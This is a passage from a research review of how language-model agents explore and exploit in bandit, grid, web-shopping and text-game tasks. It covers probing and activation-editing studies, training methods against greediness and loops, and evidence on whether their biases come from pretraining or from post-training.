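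prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are activations. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known answers, leave the language model unchanged, and test the formula on new examples. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain the information in a fairly simple form.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained probes on model activations to predict how good each available action was. They studied Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have no extended reasoning and were told not to explain their choices, and GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort. They took all activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything.

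In the grid task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5×5 map. It sees only the four neighboring squares, but the prompt keeps a record of every square seen so far. The value of a move is the negative of the number of steps left to the goal after that move, assuming unseen squares are free. The best move therefore depends only on information the agent has.

The other task was the shopping site WebShop, where the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 continuations sampled from the same model. The table shows how often the probe and the model's own choice were each right in the same situations.

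| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

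In the grid, the probe identified the best move nearly every time the model chose a worse one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models can represent the value of actions without reliably using it.

The WebShop choices were right only 49 to 55 percent of the time, about chance for a choice between two products. They were also almost unrelated to the probe's answers. The probe was right and the choice wrong in 40 to 44 percent of cases, close to the 37 to 43 percent expected if the two were completely unrelated.

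### Whether the model can use what a probe finds

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use to make its choices. The prompt contains the whole known map, so the activations will contain traces of it, and a probe trained on 1,200 maps may combine those traces in a way that the model never does.

Luo and colleagues partly address this by showing that the grid probe tracks more than the direction of the goal. When a known obstacle forced a detour, the probe still ranked the moves correctly, while a rule based on distance that ignored obstacles failed. The WebShop probe is less impressive because counting the words shared by the request and the product descriptions was already a strong predictor. In both tasks, accurate prediction alone cannot show that the information is available to whatever part of the network selects the action.

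Editing the activations is a more direct test, but changing the activation that a probe reads may not change the model's choice. Suppose two activations, x and y, always rise together when an action becomes more valuable. If the probe reads x but the choice depends on y, the probe will be perfectly accurate, yet raising x alone will not affect the choice.

Luo and colleagues did find that pushing activations in the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. They therefore measured how activations change when values change. For the grid, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked or free. From each pair they took the change in the probe's predicted values, Δv, and the change in activations, Δh, and fitted a matrix B so that

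Δh ≈ B Δv

To make an action more attractive, they chose a change in value and added the corresponding change to the activations. For WebShop, they fitted the same relation to differences between products on the same page.

These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers. Neither edits of the same size in random directions nor edits from a scrambled version of B reproduced the pattern, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network. Activation patterns that accompany a change in value can therefore influence the choice, which the probe results could not establish.

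Marking a square as blocked also changes the model's information about walls, so the edit might work by making the model treat the square as a wall. Its effect therefore doesn't show that the model normally relies on value.

The edits were also unnaturally large. Two moves from the same square can change the remaining distance by amounts that differ by at most two steps, because the agent can always go back through that square. But the edits used during play corresponded to a difference of 4 steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.5 steps for the Qwen models. If it takes edits this large to change decisions, the ordinary signal may have little influence on them.

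During play, the probe selected an action and the edit pushed the model toward it. On 100 new grid maps, this raised the success rate from 14 to 30 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. The edits may not account for the whole gain, because the program also replaced moves into known walls or off the map with the highest-scoring valid move. GPT-OSS-20B's gain of six maps could also easily be chance.

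The largest WebShop gain was for Qwen2.5-32B, whose average reward (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Both averages cover the same 454 episodes, which Luo and colleagues selected because they included a choice between several products. Without edits, the model averaged 0.293 over all 1,502 tasks, so comparing that figure with 0.452 would exaggerate the benefit. If the edits changed nothing in the other tasks, the overall average would rise by only about 0.03. Reduced looping explains little of the gain, since only 2 percent of the selected episodes contained a loop without edits.

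### Errors in the internal map

Some wrong moves may be sensible given the model's mistaken internal representation of the grid. This is unlikely to be the main problem in Luo and colleagues' small grids, because a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B correctly identified 96 percent of squares as free, blocked or unseen. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model, also at low reasoning effort, on grids from 7×7 to 15×15 that were fully visible in the prompt.

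Their probe, a small neural network, identified only about 70 to 76 percent of squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but located walls poorly. A linear probe identified 39 percent on 11×11 grids, and the researchers conclude that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form.

The design of the linear probe is a simpler explanation. The probe computed a weighted sum of the activations and the coordinates of one square. The activations contributed the same amount to this sum for every square, so the probe could not use them to tell squares apart. Luo and colleagues gave each square its own weights, which avoids this problem.

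Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's wrong moves against the map that their neural probe had recovered. On average, 57.9 percent of these moves would have been right if that map were accurate. For example, if the map places the goal too far left, a wrong move to the left makes sense. On this account, these errors come from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to use it properly.

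This figure probably overstates the share of errors that a bad map causes, because an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves were right more often on the true grid (87 percent) than on the recovered one (82.5 percent), whereas one would expect the reverse if the recovered map were guiding them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model represents each position imprecisely, so reducing it to one square loses information. Allowing several possible positions improved the match, but it also lets more moves count as right.

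After the model reasoned, probes recovered the map less accurately (60 percent, down from 75 percent before reasoning) but predicted the next move more accurately (66.5 percent, up from 41.5). Luo and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B only before it reasoned, so the values they found may be harder to recover by the time the model chooses.

Arghal and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing so in a single layer, which leaves the original information intact in the other layers, changed none of 456 actions, but replacing them in all layers at once did change the model's actions. Luo and colleagues changed choices by editing single layers, but their edits were much larger than natural differences.

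The researchers also rotated and mirrored their grids and found no significant change in performance. This is weak evidence against a preference for moving up and right, because the test could easily miss one. If the starts and goals are spread evenly, such a preference helps in some grids and hurts in others, so its effects largely cancel out. Counting the wrong moves in each direction would be a better test.

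When parts of the grid were hidden, even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and moved toward dead ends it had already seen. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They observed that its reasoning focused on the next step and neglected its past moves, although the prompt included them.

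## What further training and added exploration rules change

Further training can raise a small model's average bandit reward to the level of UCB, but some models more often stop choosing the best arm after training than before it. Having a program try every arm first also helps a great deal, without any training. Agents trained not to repeat useless actions repeat far fewer of them, though they don't always complete more tasks.

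Unlike a warning about names or a summary of past results, the methods in this section change more than the prompt. Some change the model's weights by training it on rewards or on an expert algorithm's choices. Others leave the weights alone and use a program to control how the model explores.

### Training on rewards

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B by trial and error on bandits of 50 rounds. The training repeats these steps:

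1. The model reads the record and writes up to 256 tokens of reasoning and an action.
2. A program extracts the action and draws a reward. If it finds no valid action, it subtracts 5.
3. After the run, the program adds up the rewards from each round to the end and compares the total with a baseline.
4. It adjusts the weights so that text followed by high totals becomes more likely and text followed by low totals less likely. Limits on the updates keep the model close to its original version.

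The third step lets a model learn to explore. Trying a new arm often lowers reward at first and raises it only in later rounds, so training on immediate rewards alone would favor greedy choices. But later rewards also depend on luck and on later choices, which makes it hard to tell which early choices helped.

After 30,000 updates, the share of arms that Gemma 2 2B tried had risen by 12 percentage points on bandits it had not seen in training, despite a fall at 10,000 updates. Its frequency bias also weakened. When the record contained at most ten repeats of an action, the model chose the most frequent action 35 percent of the time, down from 70 percent. With many repeats, it still chose that action often.

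Choices of actions that were neither the most frequent nor the best-rewarded rose from 8 to 35 percent, accounting for most of the difference. These actions include untried arms but also arms that had already given poor rewards, so some of the increase may not be useful exploration.

A bonus of 1 for each untried arm the model chose during training had a larger effect, but it raised the share of arms tried only from 50 to about 70 percent, even though the bonus was large. The arms' true averages came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the first try of a typical arm earned as much, on average, as an arm better than 84 percent of the others.

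Written reasoning was essential to these gains. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained model that reasoned. Doubling the token limit to 512 raised the 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model.

Reward training also worked in tic-tac-toe. The 2B model's average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing. However, it needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to play well.

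Schmied and colleagues also conclude that reward training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence for this is less direct, because they trained only the two smaller models but ran their test with UCB calculations on the untrained 27B model.

### Imitating UCB

A model can learn more easily from an expert algorithm, because it can copy each choice without waiting to see the reward. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the record of past choices and rewards. They compared agents by win rate, the share of comparisons in which an agent earned significantly more reward than another agent on the same task. Ties do not count as wins.

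After training, the best version of Flash had a win rate of 65.6 percent across 16 kinds of bandit. The untrained model reached 34.8 percent with a summary of past results and 50.2 percent when the prompt also included example runs by UCB. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60.0 percent, and UCB itself reached 90.6 percent. Win rate doesn't measure how much reward an agent lost, so Flash's 65.6 percent is not its share of the possible reward.

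The result depended heavily on how the model's past choices and rewards were presented. The version that won 65.6 percent of comparisons learned from raw lists of choices and rewards. When Nie and colleagues used summaries for both training and testing, the trained model won only 28.3 percent, fewer than the untrained model won with similar summaries.

On a harder task, recommending films to users with different tastes, the trained Flash came close to the win rate of a version of UCB designed for such tasks (89.3 percent against 96.4). But its prompt included an estimated rating and an exploration bonus for every film, both calculated by a program, so the model only had to add the two numbers and pick the film with the largest sum. Without these numbers, the trained model's win rate was 28.6 percent, so much of its performance depended on the program's calculations.

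Schmied and colleagues had more success with direct imitation. They trained Gemma 2 2B on 32,000 UCB runs, and the model achieved about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the training examples included written reasoning.

### Good averages and abandoned arms

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, examined how trained models reach such averages. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five-arm bandits of 50 rounds and tested them over 300 rounds. The models saw a summary of past results and wrote out their reasoning.

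The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on its main training task, with 64 runs per agent. One version learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations, and another was rewarded whenever its choice matched UCB's. A third learned from the bandit's rewards, and the fourth from a less noisy score based on the arms' true averages. The last two columns count suffix failures.

| Agent | Average reward | Rounds on best arm | Failures from round 50 | Failures from round 150 |
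|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 4 | 4 |
| Reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 5 | 6 |
| Bandit rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Score from true averages | 1.01 | 81% | 2 | 4 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 2 | 3 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 16 | 16 |

All four trained versions earned about as much as UCB, but each abandoned the best arm in some runs, which the untrained model never did. The trained versions chose the best arm almost every time in many runs, but hardly ever chose it in a few.

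An average can hide this. In an invented example, two agents each play ten runs of a bandit where each wrong choice loses 0.2. Agent A explores steadily and loses 12 in every run. Agent B settles on an arm quickly, which works in nine runs but leaves it on a wrong arm for the whole of the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in each of nine runs | 12 | 4 |
| Regret in the tenth run | 12 | 60 |
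| Average after 300 rounds | 12 | 9.6 |
| Average after 3,000 rounds | about 17 | about 64 |

After 300 rounds, B has the lower average regret, and its median of 4 looks even better. By 3,000 rounds, B's one bad run has accumulated a regret of 600, while A's regret has grown only logarithmically. B is the better agent if the task ends after 300 rounds and only the average matters, but it is a poor choice if every run has to go reasonably well.

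The evidence that training increases such failures is only suggestive. The difference between six failures after training and UCB's three could easily be chance. The difference between six and the untrained model's zero is less likely to be, since two equally reliable agents would differ that much only about 3 times in 100. But any agent that starts to act on what it has learned will sometimes settle on the wrong arm, and the untrained model avoided this partly by switching so often. It chose the arm with the best average so far in only 65 percent of rounds, compared with 92 to 97 percent for the trained versions.

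The written reasoning gives a better reason for concern. The version rewarded for matching UCB came to use a slightly different formula, which appeared in 98 percent of its reasoning:

standard UCB: average + C √(ln t / n)

learned version: average + C √(ln(n + 1) / n)

Here t is the round, n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm, and C is a constant set to 0.5. In the standard formula, the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing with t, while in the learned version it stays the same until the agent tries the arm again.

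If one arm has averaged 0.3 over two tries while another keeps averaging 1.0, standard UCB returns to the first arm around round 150, when that arm's bonus has grown to 0.79. In the learned version, the bonus stays at 0.37 and the score at 0.67, so the agent never returns. The model also made many arithmetic errors, so it did not follow even this formula exactly.

*When Greedy Wins* offers the plausible explanation that, late in a run, UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a model can get most of the reward for matching UCB by being greedy. The few rounds in which UCB explores have little influence on training.

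### Adding exploration without training

A program can also supply the exploration that a model lacks. The simplest such rule is to try every arm once at the start. In tests by Schmied and colleagues, this rule brought Gemma 2 27B's performance close to UCB's without further training, because the model's main weakness was gathering information, not using it.

Trying everything is impossible in a text game, where the player can type almost any command. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, designed a method for such cases. At each step, the model decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 possible actions, and a program removes those already used in the same situation. The program then gives each remaining action a score:

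score = 0.8 × m − 0.2 × v

Here m is the average log-probability the model gives to the action's tokens, and v is the variance of those log-probabilities. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high v often means that part of the command makes no sense. The program draws an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). All candidates are equally likely when λ is 0, but when λ is 40, an action that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 55 times as likely to be drawn.

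In text games, the model sets λ itself. For bandits, Gurjar and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 40 over the run so that the agent explored early and exploited later. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the five-arm bandit with a gap of 0.2, in 20 runs of 500 rounds. DORA reduced regret from 90.0 at temperature 0 to 28.7, compared with 17.6 for UCB, and had no suffix failures.

The starting regret of 90 was extremely poor, equal to that of an agent that pressed a single arm throughout each run and happened to pick the best one in 2 of the 20 runs. Raising the temperature to 1.5 also eliminated suffix failures and cut regret to 34.6, a reduction about 90 percent as large as DORA's. Most of the benefit in this bandit could therefore come from randomness.

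Raising the sampling temperature hurt Llama in the text game TextWorld, where a command has several words and a few unlikely tokens can ruin it. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, Llama's score fell from 39 percent of the maximum to zero, while DORA raised the score to 45 percent. Picking at random from DORA's list of candidates did worse than not using DORA, so how DORA scores the candidates seems to matter.

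Llama also got into 185 loops in TextWorld with DORA, compared with more than 600 with each of five prompting methods. Part of this drop occurs because the program removes repeated actions whenever the agent explores. The game scores are better evidence of useful exploration, and they were mixed. In another set of games, Llama scored 53 percent with DORA and 60 percent with ReAct, which prompts the model to alternate reasoning and actions. DORA also needs the model's token probabilities, which most companies that sell access to closed models do not provide.

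### Training agents out of loops

Blocking a repeated action does not stop a model from proposing it. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues used a program to block any tool call that Qwen3-8B had already made and give the model the earlier result instead. The model still proposed such a call in 71 percent of tasks, about as often as without the block.

They then trained the model on its own loops. Whenever it repeated a call and got the same result, they paired that call with the first later action that broke the loop. The training made the loop-breaking action more likely and the repeated call less likely, given the same history. It needed no human labels or information about whether the task had succeeded.

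The table shows results on held-out tasks in the same tool-use environment, with summaries in place of older steps.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before | Runs with a loop, after | Tasks solved, before | Tasks solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

Training on both sides of each pair mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the actions that broke loops, 37.7 percent of its runs still contained a loop.

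The trained 8B model also took fewer steps, 4.7 per task instead of 15.0. This saves money but makes the drop in loops harder to interpret, because a shorter run has fewer chances to repeat anything. Since the model solved about as many tasks as before, it may have partly learned to stop sooner on tasks it was going to fail. The 32B model's higher success rate is better evidence that avoiding loops can help a model solve more tasks.

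Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, instead added a penalty to the training reward. Each time an agent gets an observation it has already had in that run, it loses one fortieth of the reward for finishing the task. Among runs of the same length, fewer repeats mean more distinct observations, so a smaller total penalty means that the agent has seen more of its surroundings.

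Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on household tasks in AlfWorld and on the shopping site WebShop. In AlfWorld, repeats made up 11.5 percent of steps for the agent trained with a penalty, compared with 45.3 percent for an agent trained with another reward method and no penalty. The agent without the penalty still solved most of its tasks, so ordinary reward training can produce a successful agent that wastes nearly half its steps. In WebShop, the difference was small (40.8 percent with the penalty and 43.3 percent without).

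The two agents differed in more than the penalty, but a second experiment changed only the penalty. After 100 training steps, the penalty had reduced repeated observations from 62 to 37 percent in homes the agent had not seen. The agent also found the object it was looking for in 86 percent of those runs instead of 65 percent.

The same penalty would be harmful in a bandit, where repeated results still count as evidence.

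### How far the gains carry over

Most of these gains extend to tasks that closely resemble the training. After training on easy five-arm bandits, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a win rate of 48 percent on hard 20-arm ones, compared with 34 percent for the untrained model, or 43 percent with example runs in its prompt. The Qwen2.5 models could also handle runs six times as long as those in training, and Dupty and colleagues' agent did almost as well in new homes as in familiar ones.

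Imitation could fail when rewards differed from those in training. A Qwen2.5 model trained to reproduce UCB's calculations on rewards of 0 and 1 made basic arithmetic errors with negative rewards, and then often made choices that didn't follow from its calculations. The version rewarded for matching UCB's choices generalized better. The versions trained on the bandit's own results were less reliable on unfamiliar reward distributions.

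Training against loops transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training only on tool use, Qwen3-32B looped in 54.5 percent of AlfWorld runs, down from 64.9 percent, and solved more tasks. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on loops from several environments. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this version still looped in 83.5 percent of runs, down from 96.5 percent, and its success rate fell from 3.5 to 1.5 percent. On a web research benchmark, it almost stopped looping but did not become more accurate.

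The effect of general training in reasoning is harder to judge, because most studies compare different models or switch reasoning on and off in the same one. Harris and Slivkins found reasoning models the most promising at exploitation. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, reasoning also made models explore more like people in bandit tasks with stable rewards, but the same models avoided uncertain arms when rewards drifted. GPT-5 still settled on one peer too early, and Opus 4.7 found worse candidates with reasoning than without it.

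Reasoning training therefore probably improves how models interpret evidence across many tasks, while its effect on how they gather evidence varies by task. A direct test would train a model to reason about mathematics or programming and compare its behavior on bandit tasks before and after the training. None of these experiments did that, and the models they trained were all small or are now old.

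## Whether the biases come from the training text

If a model predicts a higher payoff from a button called "phenomenal" than from one called "repulsive", it almost certainly learned to do so from text. Researchers have suggested sources in the training text for the other biases in sequential choice tasks, but they haven't tested these suggestions. Good tests exist, but researchers have mainly used them to study other biases, such as gender stereotypes and errors of judgment on single questions.

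### Five possible sources

If a bias comes from a pattern in the pretraining text, the same network trained in the same way on text without that pattern should show less of the bias. A claim about the source of a bias is therefore testable only if it specifies the pattern. The table shows how each of five sources could produce frequency bias.

| Possible source | How it could make a model choose the most frequent action |
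|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Writers often describe people who carry on with what they are doing |
| Prediction objective | Copying an earlier phrase helps to predict almost any text |
| Network architecture | The network's design makes copying easy to learn |
| Post-training | Training on preferred answers makes the model more certain of its favorite action |
| Prompt | The record repeats one line many times and doesn't explain that the early choices were guesses |

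The training text, the training objective and the architecture can jointly produce a bias. For example, a model learns to copy only if the text contains repeats, the objective rewards predicting them and the network is able to copy. Asking what share of a bias comes from each source therefore makes little sense. Researchers can only measure how much the bias changes when they alter one source and hold the others fixed. Many claims about "pretraining" lack this kind of controlled comparison, because two pretrained models usually differ in text, architecture and other ways.

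### Matching a bias to counts in the text

The weakest of four available tests is to look for a pattern in the training text that resembles the bias. Lin, Fu and colleagues did this for a bias in how models recall facts in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to infer that "B is A".

The researchers trained six open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on invented facts about fictional celebrities. Some facts began with the name and others with the description. The models answered 65 to 78 percent of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly when the fact had begun with the name, but only 22 to 31 percent, about chance, when it had begun with the description. They also tended to start from names when recalling facts about real celebrities. When four of the chat models had to write down a relevant fact before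 answering, they made a name the subject in at least 91 percent of cases.

To look for a source, Lin and colleagues sampled 16,400 English Wikipedia articles and extracted the sentences containing a person's name. A language model classified these sentences, and in 76.9 percent of the valid ones, a person's name was the subject. The classifications agreed with human judgment in 94.4 percent of 500 checked cases.

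This match is suggestive, but it compares one count with one bias, and many other features of English could fit the bias equally well. The count also includes sentences such as "Lowe coached briefly", which describe what someone did rather than who they are. The researchers ruled out one other explanation, the length of names, by showing that the bias persisted when the names were as long as the descriptions. They acknowledge that strictly measuring the training text's contribution would require the full text or a model trained from scratch.

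Word counts from the training text are more convincing evidence if the bias varies with them. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared 220 occupations using OLMo 7B, a model whose training text, Dolma, is public. They sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. Then they had OLMo write about the same occupations.

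Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the training text, Dolma. The base model (the model before post-training) closely followed the differences between occupations and exaggerated the imbalance. On average, an occupation was 25 percentage points from an even gender split in Dolma and 35 points from one in the model's output. A general preference for male words could not explain why the output varied between occupations as the text did. However, other features of the text may vary with these word counts, so the correlation doesn't prove that the counted words caused the bias.

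The closest evidence of this kind for sequential choices concerns repeated words. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation between repetition in training data and repetition in a model's output. In an experiment, preventing a model from attending to some of the repeated words during training made its output much less repetitive. This supports a link between repetitive training text and repetitive output, but the models were not choosing actions or receiving rewards.

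### Comparing models before and after post-training

If a bias appears only after post-training, pretraining text alone cannot explain it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests the base version of Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions on repeated games. Three were trained with stages of a public recipe called Tulu, and the fourth with the recipe of Meta, Llama's developer.

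In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds, with the earlier rounds in its prompt. The opposing program used the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that would beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The models chose without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

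| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, example answers only | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, with preference training | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe including rewards | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's post-training | −50 | −38 |

The base model also did best among the versions with 8 billion parameters. Every post-trained version was more certain of its next move after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

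Post-training therefore made these models more predictable in a sequential choice task, so it is a plausible source of greediness too. But randomness of any kind helps in these games. A base model that ignored the earlier rounds and moved at random would do very well in them but badly in a bandit task. To show that post-training reduces exploration, researchers would have to run both the base and post-trained models on a bandit task and check whether the base model also learns which arm is best.

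West and Potts also asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7, as people often do. The base models' answers were much more evenly spread, but 7 was already their most common choice. Pretraining may therefore have produced a weak preference that post-training strengthened.

Thaler and colleagues found that post-training can also reverse a bias. OLMo's base model underrepresented women in most occupations, while the version whose post-training included pairs of preferred and rejected answers overrepresented them. This comparison is less controlled because the base model completed unfinished sentences, while the post-trained versions answered questions.

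A broader comparison gives weaker evidence about causes. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments and concluded that both size and training on human feedback matter for performance and for similarity to people. Their statistical analysis accounted for models built on the same base, but models from different developers also differ in many other ways.

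Even a well-controlled comparison between a base model and its post-trained version may not reveal whether post-training created a bias or brought out a tendency that the base model already had but did not show. Separating these possibilities requires giving the same post-training to different base models.

### Swapping post-training data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied this question with OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Post-training had affected the two models differently. For example, one test measured whether a model's judgment of a valid argument depends on how believable the conclusion is. Both base models scored close to zero, but after their original post-training OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

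The researchers trained each base model on its own instruction data and on the other model's. One dataset was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and the other was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Repeating each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some of the starting values, produced 12 models. Biases should be more similar among models trained on the same instruction data if that data determined them, and among models with the same base if pretraining did.

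They measured 32 biases with pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked a model what share of something to allocate, either directly or after first asking whether the share should be more than 74 percent. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1. They then calculated how far apart the models were across all 32 scores.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
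|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct. Grouping by base model produced more distinct groups than grouping by instruction data, and in this comparison only the base-model grouping was statistically significant. Most models built on OLMo had negative scores on the test of believable conclusions, and most built on T5 had positive ones, regardless of the instruction data.

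Pretraining clearly mattered more than the choice of instruction data, but a score of 0.104 means the groups still overlapped a lot. The average scores from the three seeds also correlated only moderately with those of the original post-trained models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). The researchers used a less compute-intensive training method and a smaller version of Flan, which may explain some of the difference.

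The experiment also cannot show that the training text was the cause. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture, and T5 learned by filling in missing stretches of text rather than predicting the next token. The researchers found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had post-trained. Those two models are much more alike than OLMo and T5, which makes architecture a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

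Several of the 32 biases resemble those in sequential choice tasks. Status quo bias, a preference for keeping the current option, resembles repeating the last action. Loss aversion and the framing effect resemble the stronger reaction to negative rewards, and anchoring resembles holding on to an early impression. But Itzhak and colleagues tested the biases with single questions, so the models never received the result of a choice. A model that chooses the current option in a hypothetical question might still stop pressing a button that keeps producing losses.

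### Retraining on altered text

The strongest test changes the training text and nothing else. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made this possible with *Pythia*, releasing 16 models together with their training text and its exact order. To study gender bias, they took saved copies of four models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and repeated the last 7 percent of training (21 billion tokens) in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

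On a test of choosing a pronoun for a worker in a given occupation, all four models made fewer stereotyped choices than before. The largest switched from favoring stereotyped pronouns to favoring the opposite. Bias also fell on a second test, which compares the probabilities of more and less stereotyped sentences, though the scores fluctuated during training. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

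Because nothing else changed, the pronouns must have caused the difference. The result shows that text can change the bias, but it doesn't show how much of the original bias came from the original pronouns. The replacement went in only one direction, so the altered text was heavily feminine rather than balanced. The replacement also came at the end of training, where it could have counteracted a bias from any source.

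Training from scratch avoids the second problem. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made this practical by using small models that learn from about 100 million words. One training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older standard model. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the text 59 percent longer. As a control, they trained another model on text in which they had duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. The reversed copies clearly limited gender bias, while the random copies reduced it only a little. Repeating the main experiment with four random seeds gave consistent results.

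In a second experiment, deleting the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3 percent of the total, reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. But when a language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have added that model's own style and biases to the text.

These small models learn mainly by filling in hidden words, and their language ability is too limited for a bandit prompt. In the closest experiment on sequential choices, Laskin and colleagues altered the training data and measured exploration, but their data contained actions and rewards instead of ordinary text.

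### Why removing a bias does not reveal its source

Schmied and colleagues attribute frequency bias to pretraining and give this as a reason to try training on rewards. That training weakened the bias, cutting Gemma 2 2B's rate of frequent choices from 70 to 35 percent when the record had few repeats. The reduction doesn't show where the bias came from.

To see why, express the two rates as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and suppose that each source simply adds to the total:

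before training: text + architecture + earlier post-training = 0.85

after training: 0.85 − 1.47 = −0.62

The reward depends only on the model's actions, so the same correction of −1.47 would work whether the original 0.85 came from the text, the architecture or a mixture of sources.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen and colleagues improved language models' bandit play both by training them to imitate UCB and by training them on rewards. The two methods suggest different causes for the models' original weakness, so the success of either one doesn't establish the cause. The trained models also became greedier, which shows that greedy play can develop during training on bandits. Finding it in a model is therefore not enough to attribute it to the pretraining text.

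Failure to remove a bias is equally hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues extended their training from 3 to 20 passes through the description-first facts, and the models still answered at about chance. The bias is therefore hard to remove by that method, but such a bias could come from the architecture as easily as from the training text.

### The likely source of each bias

The argument that the biases come from the training text is strongest for the effect of names. An untrained network has no information about what "Arid Desert" means, so it must learn from text that deserts make poor farmland. Austin and colleagues attribute the effect to pretraining, although they did not count any training text or test base models. Post-training text could also contribute.

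But learned associations explain only which arm a model predicts will be best, not why the name affects its choices so much. Both models surely have some information about deserts, yet with misleading field names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored normally while OLMo had nearly the worst possible regret. The models probably differ in how they use what they have learned, which could depend on post-training, size or the amount of reasoning.

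Austin and colleagues attribute the effect of negative rewards to how pretraining text usually presents rewards. If most scores and ratings in the text are positive, a negative number would look like an unusually bad result. This is plausible and easy to check by counting, but they did not count. Another serious possibility is that the effect comes from the prompt, which never stated the range of possible rewards.

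The evidence that frequency bias comes from pretraining is mostly an analogy with the copycat problem. *Repetition In Repetition Out* adds some indirect support, but Gemma 2 27B showed little of the bias despite its pretraining. Copying also helps to predict almost any natural text, so the bias might persist even if people wrote about very different things. I would therefore attribute the bias to pretraining as a whole with moderate confidence, but not to any particular pattern in the text.

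Greediness has at least two plausible sources. Pretraining text may contain few examples of people who try something new and then make good use of what they learn. Post-training may also make a model commit too firmly to one action, as it did in the games of West and Potts. No experiment has compared the two.

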